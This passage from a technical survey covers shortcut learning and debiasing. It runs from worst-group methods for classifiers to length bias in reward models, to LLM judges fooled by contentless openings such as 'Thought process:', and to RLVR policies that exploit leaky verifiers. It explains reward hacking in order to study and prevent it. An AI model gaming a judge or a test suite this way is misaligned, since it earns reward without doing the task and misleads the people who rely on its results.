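| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three tests, and MultiNLI fails the third. MultiNLI is also the only dataset on which Idrissi and colleagues found a clear advantage for group DRO over simple balancing, so that advantage may have little to do with shortcuts. However, MultiNLI's failure is uncertain because Bell and colleagues compared it mostly with benchmarks that use image models, and they note that K values from image models and language models aren't comparable.

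The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is less worrying because NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mainly from something other than a shortcut.

Four methods had high and stable worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks: group DRO, the balancing methods ReWeight and ReSample, and CRT, which retrains the last layer with balanced sampling.

Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners compute K for their own dataset and use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. The method chosen this way was best or tied for best on five of eight test datasets. But the gains were small, and on one dataset it did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Always using ReSample would have done about half a point better on average across the eight. Computing K also requires group labels. For most practitioners, a simple balancing method is a reasonable default.

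### When exceptions are very scarce

The standard benchmarks have at least 56 training examples in their smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested much smaller groups. They cut four image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions of each, one with the shortcut in both classes and one with it in a single class. In these eight datasets, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. A ninth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

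They first trained a network on each dataset with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods, including DFR and group DRO. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the edited image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, CFKD adds it to the training data under its original label. CFKD can therefore create exceptions to the spurious correlation even when the dataset has none.

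These are the means over the nine datasets, with perfect group labels for the four methods that need them:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The comparison favors CFKD, which Bender helped develop. CFKD's teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such source of information. Even so, on one version of a cancer dataset, CFKD left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

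The low scores for DFR and group DRO partly reflect the study's design. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender ran DFR on training images instead of held-out ones. In most cases it had only 32 images, all of which the network already classified correctly, so the loss was near zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images, of which the network still got 18% wrong, and worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. Group DRO also started from a network that had usually fitted its training data, so the study doesn't show how well it would do if used from the start of training.

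The researchers also tried to get group labels automatically, by clustering images according to what had influenced the network's predictions. They got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In another, only 20% of the images assigned to a minority group belonged there.

### Choosing settings on too little data, or on the wrong data

If each minority group has two validation images, a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on each group. A model that is right half the time on a group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly. If a search tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75^20, or more than 99%.

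Delzer and Bender saw this effect. Validation scores consistently overestimated test scores and sometimes led to the wrong settings. On one face dataset, P-ClArC scored best on the validation set when it changed the first layer, but best on the test set when it changed the sixth. On the follicle dataset with automatic group labels, choosing among the leading models by validation score was no better than choosing at random.

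In the standard benchmarks, exceptions to the shortcut are often much more common in the validation set than in the training set. Tuning on such a validation set uses information about how the shortcut will fail in the test, which a practitioner may not have. Published scores can depend heavily on this information. For example, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it without group labels.

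Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled data should also train on it, as DFR does. The final check then needs data that was not used for training or tuning, preferably from a new source, such as another hospital.

### Several shortcuts at once

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for testing what happens when there is a second shortcut. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars appear on a matching background and 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two shortcuts are independent, so both fail together in only 0.25% of the images.

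The table shows accuracy on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data, then how many points it drops when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Accuracy | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
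| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | None | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | None | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

A practitioner who knew only about the background would think group DRO had worked, since the loss on unusual backgrounds fell from about 15 points to 4. But the loss on unusual objects more than doubled. (Learned reward models can show a similar substitution of one bias for another.)

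JTT doesn't require the user to know the shortcuts, but it corrects whichever one its first model has learned. After one epoch of training, that model's predictions matched the background on 83% of the validation images and the object on 61%. After two epochs, they matched each on about 71%. The extra epoch changed which shortcut JTT reduced and which it made worse.

Labeling both shortcuts helps, but it splits the data into smaller groups. According to the appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, and both shortcuts fail in only 10 of those 4,000. Subsampling all eight groups to that size leaves 80 images. The resulting model's accuracy drops little on unusual images, mainly because it is low on all images. When both shortcuts fail, its accuracy is 64.8%, compared with 75.2% for group DRO.

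Li and colleagues' own method, the last-layer ensemble, trains one last layer on the original images and one for each kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or objects. Another classifier predicts which edit an image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method needs no shortcut labels, but the developer has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them.

### The cost in average accuracy

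A gain in accuracy for the worst group usually comes with a loss elsewhere, and the chest X-rays are an extreme case. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 52.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 64.2%. Random guessing between two classes would give about 50% in every group, so most of the worst-group improvement is not evidence that the model learned to recognize pneumonia.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. Suppose new data consist of the training mixture plus extra examples from the group on which ERM does worst. With the Waterbirds figures above, DFR gets more images right than ERM once the extra examples make up about 13% of the total. For AFR on chest X-rays, the threshold is about 33%. If the shortcut works as often as it did in training, ERM gets more examples right overall, though its errors still fall mostly on that group. A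 report on a debiased model should give the accuracy for every group so that readers can judge this trade.

### A decision procedure

A practitioner should first find out how many exceptions the training data contain, since this limits every method. If there are only a handful, collecting or creating more is likely to help more than a better training objective. The next step is to inspect a sample of the examples that an ERM model gets wrong. If many of them are mislabeled, methods that upweight errors will do harm. After that, the choice depends on what information is available:

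| Situation | First method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for all training data | Group subsampling, then group DRO | Too little data left, or a network that fits everything |
| Group labels for about 100 held-out examples per group | DFR | Earlier layers have lost the intended feature |
| Only a few group labels | AFR, with the labels for tuning | Errors are a poor guide to the groups |
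| A shortcut that a limited model can capture | Product of experts | The bias-only model also learns the task |
| An unknown shortcut | AFR or JTT | A second shortcut gets worse |
| Many wrong labels | END or POTER | Wrong labels concentrated in small groups |
| Almost no exceptions | New or edited examples | Edits that change the true class |

The figure of 100 is a rough guide, based on DFR succeeding with 93 images per group and failing with five images in total. In every row, the baseline should be a well-tuned ERM model.

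The supervised methods work when the training data contain enough exceptions to the spurious correlation for a model to learn what they have in common, and when most of those exceptions are labeled correctly. The network must also be able to learn the intended feature, and the validation data must include enough exceptions to show whether the network relies on it. Correct labels matter most because they increase the training loss when a model follows the shortcut, for example by classifying a waterbird on land as a landbird.

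## Debiasing a learned reward model or judge

The reward in reinforcement learning often comes from a model trained on labeled examples. A developer can therefore debias this model as they would a classifier, before the policy starts training. This is the easiest way to apply supervised debiasing methods to reinforcement learning, and researchers have tried several of them.

### How length becomes a shortcut

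For tasks that no program can check, such as giving advice, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and its training minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then learns to produce responses that score highly.

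Annotators tend to favor longer responses, and length is easy for a reward model to learn. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set from HH, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, in which the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would rank those pairs correctly. It would minimize its loss by scoring the longer response ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 higher, and collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that number.

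*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a reliance can arise. The feature may predict the preferred response directly, as length does here, or it may correlate with features that matter and pick up some of their predictive value. Both depend on the kinds of pairs in the data, so even unlimited data would not remove them.

Length bias does more harm in a reward model or judge than in a classifier, because the policy can raise its score just by writing longer responses.

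### Three corrections for length

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applied a product of experts to length bias. In its standard form, the product for a preference pair is equivalent to adding the main model's and the bias model's score differences before computing the loss, so the main model learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter response.

The main model had 7 billion parameters and the bias-only model had 560 million. The two models trained together on HH and a related dataset, with a higher learning rate for the smaller one. Random noise added to the smaller model's input blurred the meaning of the text but left its length intact. Only the main model supplied rewards to the policy.

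The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for one main model and from 0.28 to 0.22 for another. Accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed, rising from 66.9% to 67.5%. Starting from a version of the Alpaca model, reinforcement learning made responses to HH prompts 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the debiased one. Human annotators preferred responses from the policy trained with the debiased model 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though they compared only a limited number.

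The size of the bias-only model matters here too. One with 560 million parameters was right on 56.4% of the pairs, about what length alone would give. One with 7.1 billion was right on 66.7%, almost as many as the main model, so it must have learned a great deal besides length.

Zhao and colleagues instead measure the bias and then penalize it. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
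2. Train a small network that receives only the length of a response, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model on the preference loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's output. Every eight steps, training switches between the two models, so that the small network keeps up with changes in the bias.

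The small network can learn a curve relating bias to length, whereas several earlier methods assumed that the bias grows in proportion to length. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

The researchers trained on 30,000 pairs from HH and split the test pairs by whether the chosen response was longer. These subsets are groups as defined earlier, with length as the shortcut.

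| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points for one model and 19 for the other, with almost no change overall.

They tested the effect on a policy using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The reward model only decided which response in each pair counted as better. Using FiMi-RM instead of the ordinary Qwen model reduced average response length from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-corrected win rate against the starting model from 58.6% to 62.2%. They left out online reinforcement learning because of its cost,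 so the experiment did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit weaknesses in the corrected scores.

Zero correlation between reward and length may also be the wrong target. A thorough answer often needs to be longer, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may depend on length.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter penalty. They sort responses into bins by length and add to the preference loss

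λ × the sum over all pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The correlation between length and score can be zero even if long responses get more extreme scores than short ones, but the MMD penalty would still detect that difference. One version compares all responses across bins, and a conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected ones.

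The same penalty works for shortcuts other than length. In one experiment, researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the rest. They then trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 50 responses per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses to 92.7% of prompts contained the phrase. The first version of the penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%. These results show that the policy depended less on a stock phrase. However, the user suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so the phrase was always true and the experiment didn't test whether the policy became more likely to contradict a mistaken user.

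Which version works better depends on the data. In a test on film reviews where the shortcut was a topic such as music, the conditional version lowered the policy's accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 58%, while the other version raised it to 88%. When the shortcut was length, Wang and colleagues trained policies on the Alpaca preference data, and both versions gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

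### Several shortcuts, and pairs that should tie

A reward model can learn many shortcuts from the same data. PRISM, the method of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measures several features of each response. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and a language model rates qualities such as flattery. The loss for a pair is

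−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K)

where K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. The model therefore has to separate similar responses by a wider margin, and it can't do that with the shortcuts. A second term, weighted by λ₂, penalizes the squared correlation between the scores and each feature.

The second term probably accounts for most of the effect. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 and K never exceeds 1, the first term can increase a pair's gradient by at most a factor of e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. The listed features also include a helpfulness rating, which is an odd thing to remove from a reward.

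PRISM is a reward model trained on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences in content and style, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, slightly above the best of the 12 other models compared. But it got only 46.9% on the benchmark's hard pairs, where style tends to favor the wrong response, and three of the other models scored above 50%. A reward model can therefore score the wrong response higher when a shortcut favors it, even if its scores have almost no overall correlation with that shortcut. Policies trained with PRISM through DPO had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

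Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reweight the pairs. They edit the surface of each chosen response, for example its formatting or stock phrases, and check how much the reward model's score difference changes. Each pair gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The sensitivity is the average change, plus an extra amount for edits that make the rejected response score higher. If an edit reduces the difference from 1.0 to 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7.

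With DynaCF, a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, improved from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, and an 8-billion-parameter one improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Computing DynaCF's weights once before training gave an overall accuracy of 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training, while updating them throughout gave 73.1%. Before training, the model hasn't learned any preferences, so the weights can't reflect which pairs will teach it a shortcut. JTT, by contrast, did worse when its error set changed often. Liu, Miao and colleagues did not train a policy with DynaCF.

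Reweighting can only use the pairs that already exist. Tie training adds new ones, in which two responses are equally good but differ in the shortcut. If the reward model's score difference on such a pair is m, the loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This loss is lowest at m = 0, so training pushes the two scores together. In the earlier example, a model that used only length scored the longer response 0.32 higher. If the developer adds as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, the longer response wins 54% of the combined set, counting each tie as half a win, and the lead that minimizes the loss falls to ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16. The ties carry no information about quality, so they don't teach the model to ignore quality.

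*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model with this loss and adds pairs that differ in real quality. Moya and colleagues apply the loss to DPO, where the policy's own probabilities serve as the score. They make ties by changing only the shortcut in a preferred response, which requires knowing how to edit the shortcut without altering the rest of the response.

They also ask which ties are worth training on. The gradient of the loss is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero if the model already scores the responses equally and 0.38 at m = 2, so a simple rule is to keep the ties with the largest score differences. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about how ties vary, no other rule that uses only these differences gives a larger expected reduction, to a first approximation. In experiments that included large language models, training on the selected ties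 reduced reliance on the shortcut about as much as training on a larger number of random ties.

All these methods need a description of the shortcut, or at least a way to edit it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under some conditions a developer could instead find the relevant features by comparing annotators. If the relevant features influence every annotator and no irrelevant feature does, the developer can keep only the features that influence them all. The proof assumes that each annotator's judgment is a weighted sum of features. The method can't remove a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, because their choices wouldn't distinguish length from quality.

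### Judges that accept empty answers

RLVR also uses learned models as judges when a string comparison would be too rigid. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response is correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in such judges that they discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

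They then tested ten contentless responses on five sets of questions. Some were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were openings such as "Solution". All should be rejected, so every acceptance is a false positive. The worst case in the table is the highest false positive rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
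| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with added negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These exploits have very high universality, since one word can earn a reward on most prompts. Newer judges may do better, but larger size alone did not prevent the exploits. In the Qwen family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion.

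Most training examples that begin with a phrase like "To solve the problem" continue with a solution or an attempt at one, so they do little to train a judge to distinguish the opening from the solution. To supply counterexamples, the researchers had a model write solutions to 20,000 training questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it incorrect. They added these to the 160,000 existing examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on all 180,000.

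The last two rows of the table are the fairest comparison, because they use the same base model and original data. Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the false positives, and the added negatives removed most of the rest. None of the ten test responses appeared among the negatives, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases. It also didn't become too strict. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 without the negatives.

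Asking a judge to reason before grading was less reliable. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, the untuned 7-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on school mathematics rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving the question out of the prompt lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate on the same set from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of general reasoning questions, that judge's rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many such questions are hard to grade without knowing what was asked.

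The repair covers only responses that resemble the added ones. The researchers found new phrases that fooled GPT-4o by searching for text similar to the known phrases, and they suggest also studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a final check.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a developer corrects one bias and the policy then trains on the result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

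reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. These are the average results without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
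| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate, except on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy didn't change. A developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would therefore have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which means the penalty caused the change.

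Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and to reward models' existing tendency to favor confident answers. The accuracy loss may simply come from shorter responses leaving less room to work out the answer. Group DRO showed a similar substitution on UrbanCars when it corrected only for the background.

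### What a policy finds that a test set misses

A debiased reward model can pass every test on a fixed dataset and still fail once a policy trains on it. The usual RLHF objective subtracts β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's original probability by

exp(score / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

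Suppose that for some prompt, one response in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model wrongly score it 1 point above all other responses, which score the same. Removing the length bias does not correct this error, and a test set of ordinary responses will almost never include the flawed response. With β = 0.1, however, the ideal policy multiplies that response's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. The flawed response then makes up 69% of the policy's output. Real training may stop well short of this, but it moves in the same direction.

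The scale of the scores also matters. Doubling every score would leave the rankings, and therefore accuracy on preference pairs, unchanged. But it would have the same effect on the policy as halving β, raising the flawed response's share above 99.9%. A correction for length can change the scale unintentionally.

A test can also measure the wrong comparison. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Over a whole set of responses, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five models now favored shorter responses. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original. When the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell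 by 3.6 points in one case.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed dataset can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the dataset. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the dataset the same and changes only the starting policy, which changes the outcome but not the score.

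Testing on responses from trained policies resolves this, provided the developer can measure both true quality and the other likely biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported all of this evidence. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select among many responses or to train a policy briefly, with at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

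## What changes when the policy produces its own data

The reward-model methods correct the reward before a policy trains on it. Developers running RLVR often can't do that, because the verifier is a fixed answer key or test suite and they don't know where it errs. They can still change how the policy learns from the rewards, for instance with a version of group DRO, a bias-only model or JTT. Two differences from supervised learning make this harder.

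The first difference is that the exceptions in Waterbirds have correct labels, which count against the shortcut, whereas the verifier labels an exploit as correct.

The other difference is that the policy determines how often each kind of example appears. The Waterbirds training set has the same 56 images of waterbirds on land in every epoch, whatever the model has learned. In RLVR, the examples are the policy's own rollouts. If only 1% of rollouts on a prompt are still correct, a set of 16 contains a correct answer only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, training has nothing better than the exploit to reinforce.

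Having the policy produce its own data can also help the developer, since an exploit that the policy never produces does no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the loss of accuracy depended on the product of how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much more reward a response earned with the trigger than without it.

### Counterparts of the supervised methods

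Each supervised method has a rough counterpart in RLVR:

| Supervised method | Counterpart in RLVR | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or balancing | Give more weight to groups of prompts with low reward | A prompt that the policy exploits has full reward |
| Bias-only model | Predict the reward from the exploit's visible traits and reinforce only the remainder | Someone has to describe those traits |
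| Training twice | Train a first policy, then upweight the prompts it fails | Successful exploits don't count as failures |

Suppose that, for the earlier prompt with 4 correct answers, 4 exploits and 8 failures, every exploit contains a telltale phrase and no other rollout does. A bias-only model whose only input is whether the phrase is present would predict a reward of 1 with it and 4/12 = 0.33 without it. Subtracting this prediction from the actual reward leaves 0 for the exploits, +0.67 for the correct answers and −0.33 for the failures.

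Training would then stop reinforcing the exploits, but it wouldn't discourage them. It would also ignore any correct answer that contained the phrase. The correction works here only because the phrase separates exploits from correct answers, and the developer has to know this in advance.

### Ninety leaky prompts and ten sound ones

Worst-group training needs less information. The developer has to know which prompts are leaky, meaning that the verifier accepts an exploit on them, but doesn't have to recognize the exploit. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are leaky and the other 10 are sound, and compare three policies:

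- **Policy A** exploits every prompt.
- **Policy B** tries to solve every prompt and succeeds 60% of the time.
- **Policy C** exploits the leaky prompts and solves 60% of the sound ones.

| Policy | Reward, leaky prompts | Reward, sound prompts | Average reward | Worst-group reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
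| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 6% |

Ordinary training ranks C first, then A, then B. Worst-group training rules out A but can't distinguish B from C, even though B gives ten times as many correct answers as C.

Whether C is a real danger depends on whether the policy can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If it can't, it has to exploit both equally often. Switching from solving to exploiting then gains 0.4 of reward on a leaky prompt and loses 0.6 on a sound one. With the original proportions, exploiting raises the average reward by 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30. It no longer raises the weighted average once the sound prompts have more than 40% of the total weight. In general, an exploit raises the weighted average reward if the weighted share of prompts where it works is higher than the success rate of honest attempts.

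Training twice could achieve the same thing without group labels. If the first policy turned out like A, it would fail exactly the 10 sound prompts. Using more than six copies of each in the second training run would raise their share above 40%. A second policy that couldn't tell the prompts apart would then do better by solving them, but one that could would still end up like C.

There is a further obstacle if the policy has already become A. In supervised learning, a misclassified example always produces a gradient, so giving it more weight has an effect. In GRPO, if all the rollouts for a prompt fail, their advantages are zero and giving them more weight changes nothing. Worst-group training would correctly identify the sound prompts as A's worst group but could not improve A's performance on them.

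Such prompts also occur without exploits. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed all 64 attempts at each of about 7% of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. If every prompt is leaky, there is no sound group to upweight, and A and C both earn full reward on every prompt.

Developers first have to find the leaky prompts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set of extra tests. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often the original tests rewarded such programs during training. The labels were noisy, since only about 48% of the 2,821 such programs from one model's training were verifiably wrong when Zhang examined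 them all. A developer who has the extra tests can also use them as the reward, which makes worst-group training less necessary.

### Weighting prompts by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, have already used group DRO in RLVR, though for a different purpose. They wanted to stop training from spending most of its effort on easy prompts. Their groups are bins of prompts of similar difficulty, which they measure by pass@8, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of eight rollouts. The method works in four steps:

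1. Estimate each prompt's pass@8 from recent rollouts and assign the prompt to a bin, such as 0.6 to 0.7. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses the boundary by some margin.
2. Keep a running average of the loss in each bin.
3. Compute a weight for each bin, exp(η × average loss), where η sets how strongly the weights respond.
4. Multiply the advantages of each prompt's rollouts by the weight of its bin, up to a cap.

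Compared with plain GRPO, this raised pass@8 on a set of reasoning benchmarks from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

The method gave much of the weight to bins with a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, rather than simply giving the most to the hardest prompts. If rollouts are independent, the verifier accepts about 11% to 25% of single rollouts on prompts in these bins. One possible reason for this weighting is that step 2 uses GRPO's training loss, not the failure rate. Advantages average zero within each prompt, so this loss is only loosely related to difficulty.

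Panaganti and colleagues treat the verifier's decisions as correct and leave robustness to changes in its accuracy for later work. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), which proposes another way to reweight by difficulty, also leaves imperfect verifiers for future work. We can work out roughly what upweighting hard prompts would do when the verifier errs.

Suppose the policy produces an exploit in 5% of its rollouts on every prompt, and the verifier always accepts it. Correct answers make up 60% of rollouts on the easier prompts and 5% on the harder ones. In the table, "push" is the frequency of a kind of response times its GRPO advantage, for a large number of rollouts:

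| | Easier prompts | Harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% of rollouts | 5% of rollouts |
| Exploits | 5% of rollouts | 5% of rollouts |
| Upward push on correct answers | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Upward push on exploits | 0.04 | 0.15 |

With equal numbers of easier and harder prompts, exploits get 24% of the total upward push. If the harder prompts count three times as much, exploits get 35%, because correct answers are scarce on hard prompts and exploits make up more of what the verifier accepts there. Upweighting hard prompts also amplifies errors in the answer key. A prompt with a wrong key looks hard because the verifier rejects the right answer, so the extra weight reinforces whatever matches the wrong key. JTT has the same problem with mislabeled images.

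Once an exploit works every time on a prompt, the prompt moves into the easiest bin and loses its extra weight. By then, no weight could correct the exploit, because the prompt's advantages are all zero.

The conclusion reverses if the verifier accepts the exploit on easy prompts but rejects it on hard ones. The hard prompts then serve the same role as the sound prompts in the earlier example, so upweighting them makes exploiting less rewarding. A developer can't use pass@8 to tell which case applies, because pass@8 depends on the verifier's decisions.

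Panaganti and colleagues also tried giving harder prompts more rollouts instead of more weight, with an average of four per prompt, and saw similar gains. The extra rollouts would also make rare exploits easier to find. A policy that produces an exploit once in 100 rollouts has a 4% chance of producing it in 4 rollouts and an 11% chance in 12.

Even with an accurate verifier, concentrating training on hard problems has mixed effects. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems improved performance on the training set only slightly but increased the number of problems a model solved at least once in several attempts. With longer training, the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy problems.

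Undeserved rewards don't always do immediate harm. *FAPO* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of rollouts with correct final answers contained flawed reasoning. Rewarding these rollouts helped models improve quickly at first, but could later leave them stuck with unreliable reasoning.

### One wrong answer shared by many prompts

The example with leaky and sound prompts suggests that an exploit's success depends on how many prompts accept it. Li and colleagues, who introduced universality as a measure of this, tested the idea in a setting small enough to compute the probability of every answer to every prompt after each update, without sampling. The task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that could give any of 100 two-digit answers.

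The verifier accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer on each prompt. The wrong answer was different for every prompt in one condition, shared within groups of prompts in others, and the same for all 64 prompts in another. The number of accepted errors was the same in every condition, so the conditions differed only in how many prompts shared each wrong answer.

Before RLVR, the model gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time. Its hack fraction (the share of accepted responses that are wrong, averaged over prompts) was 0.128. The researchers had included the accepted wrong answers in 3% of the model's earlier training, so the policy didn't have to discover them.

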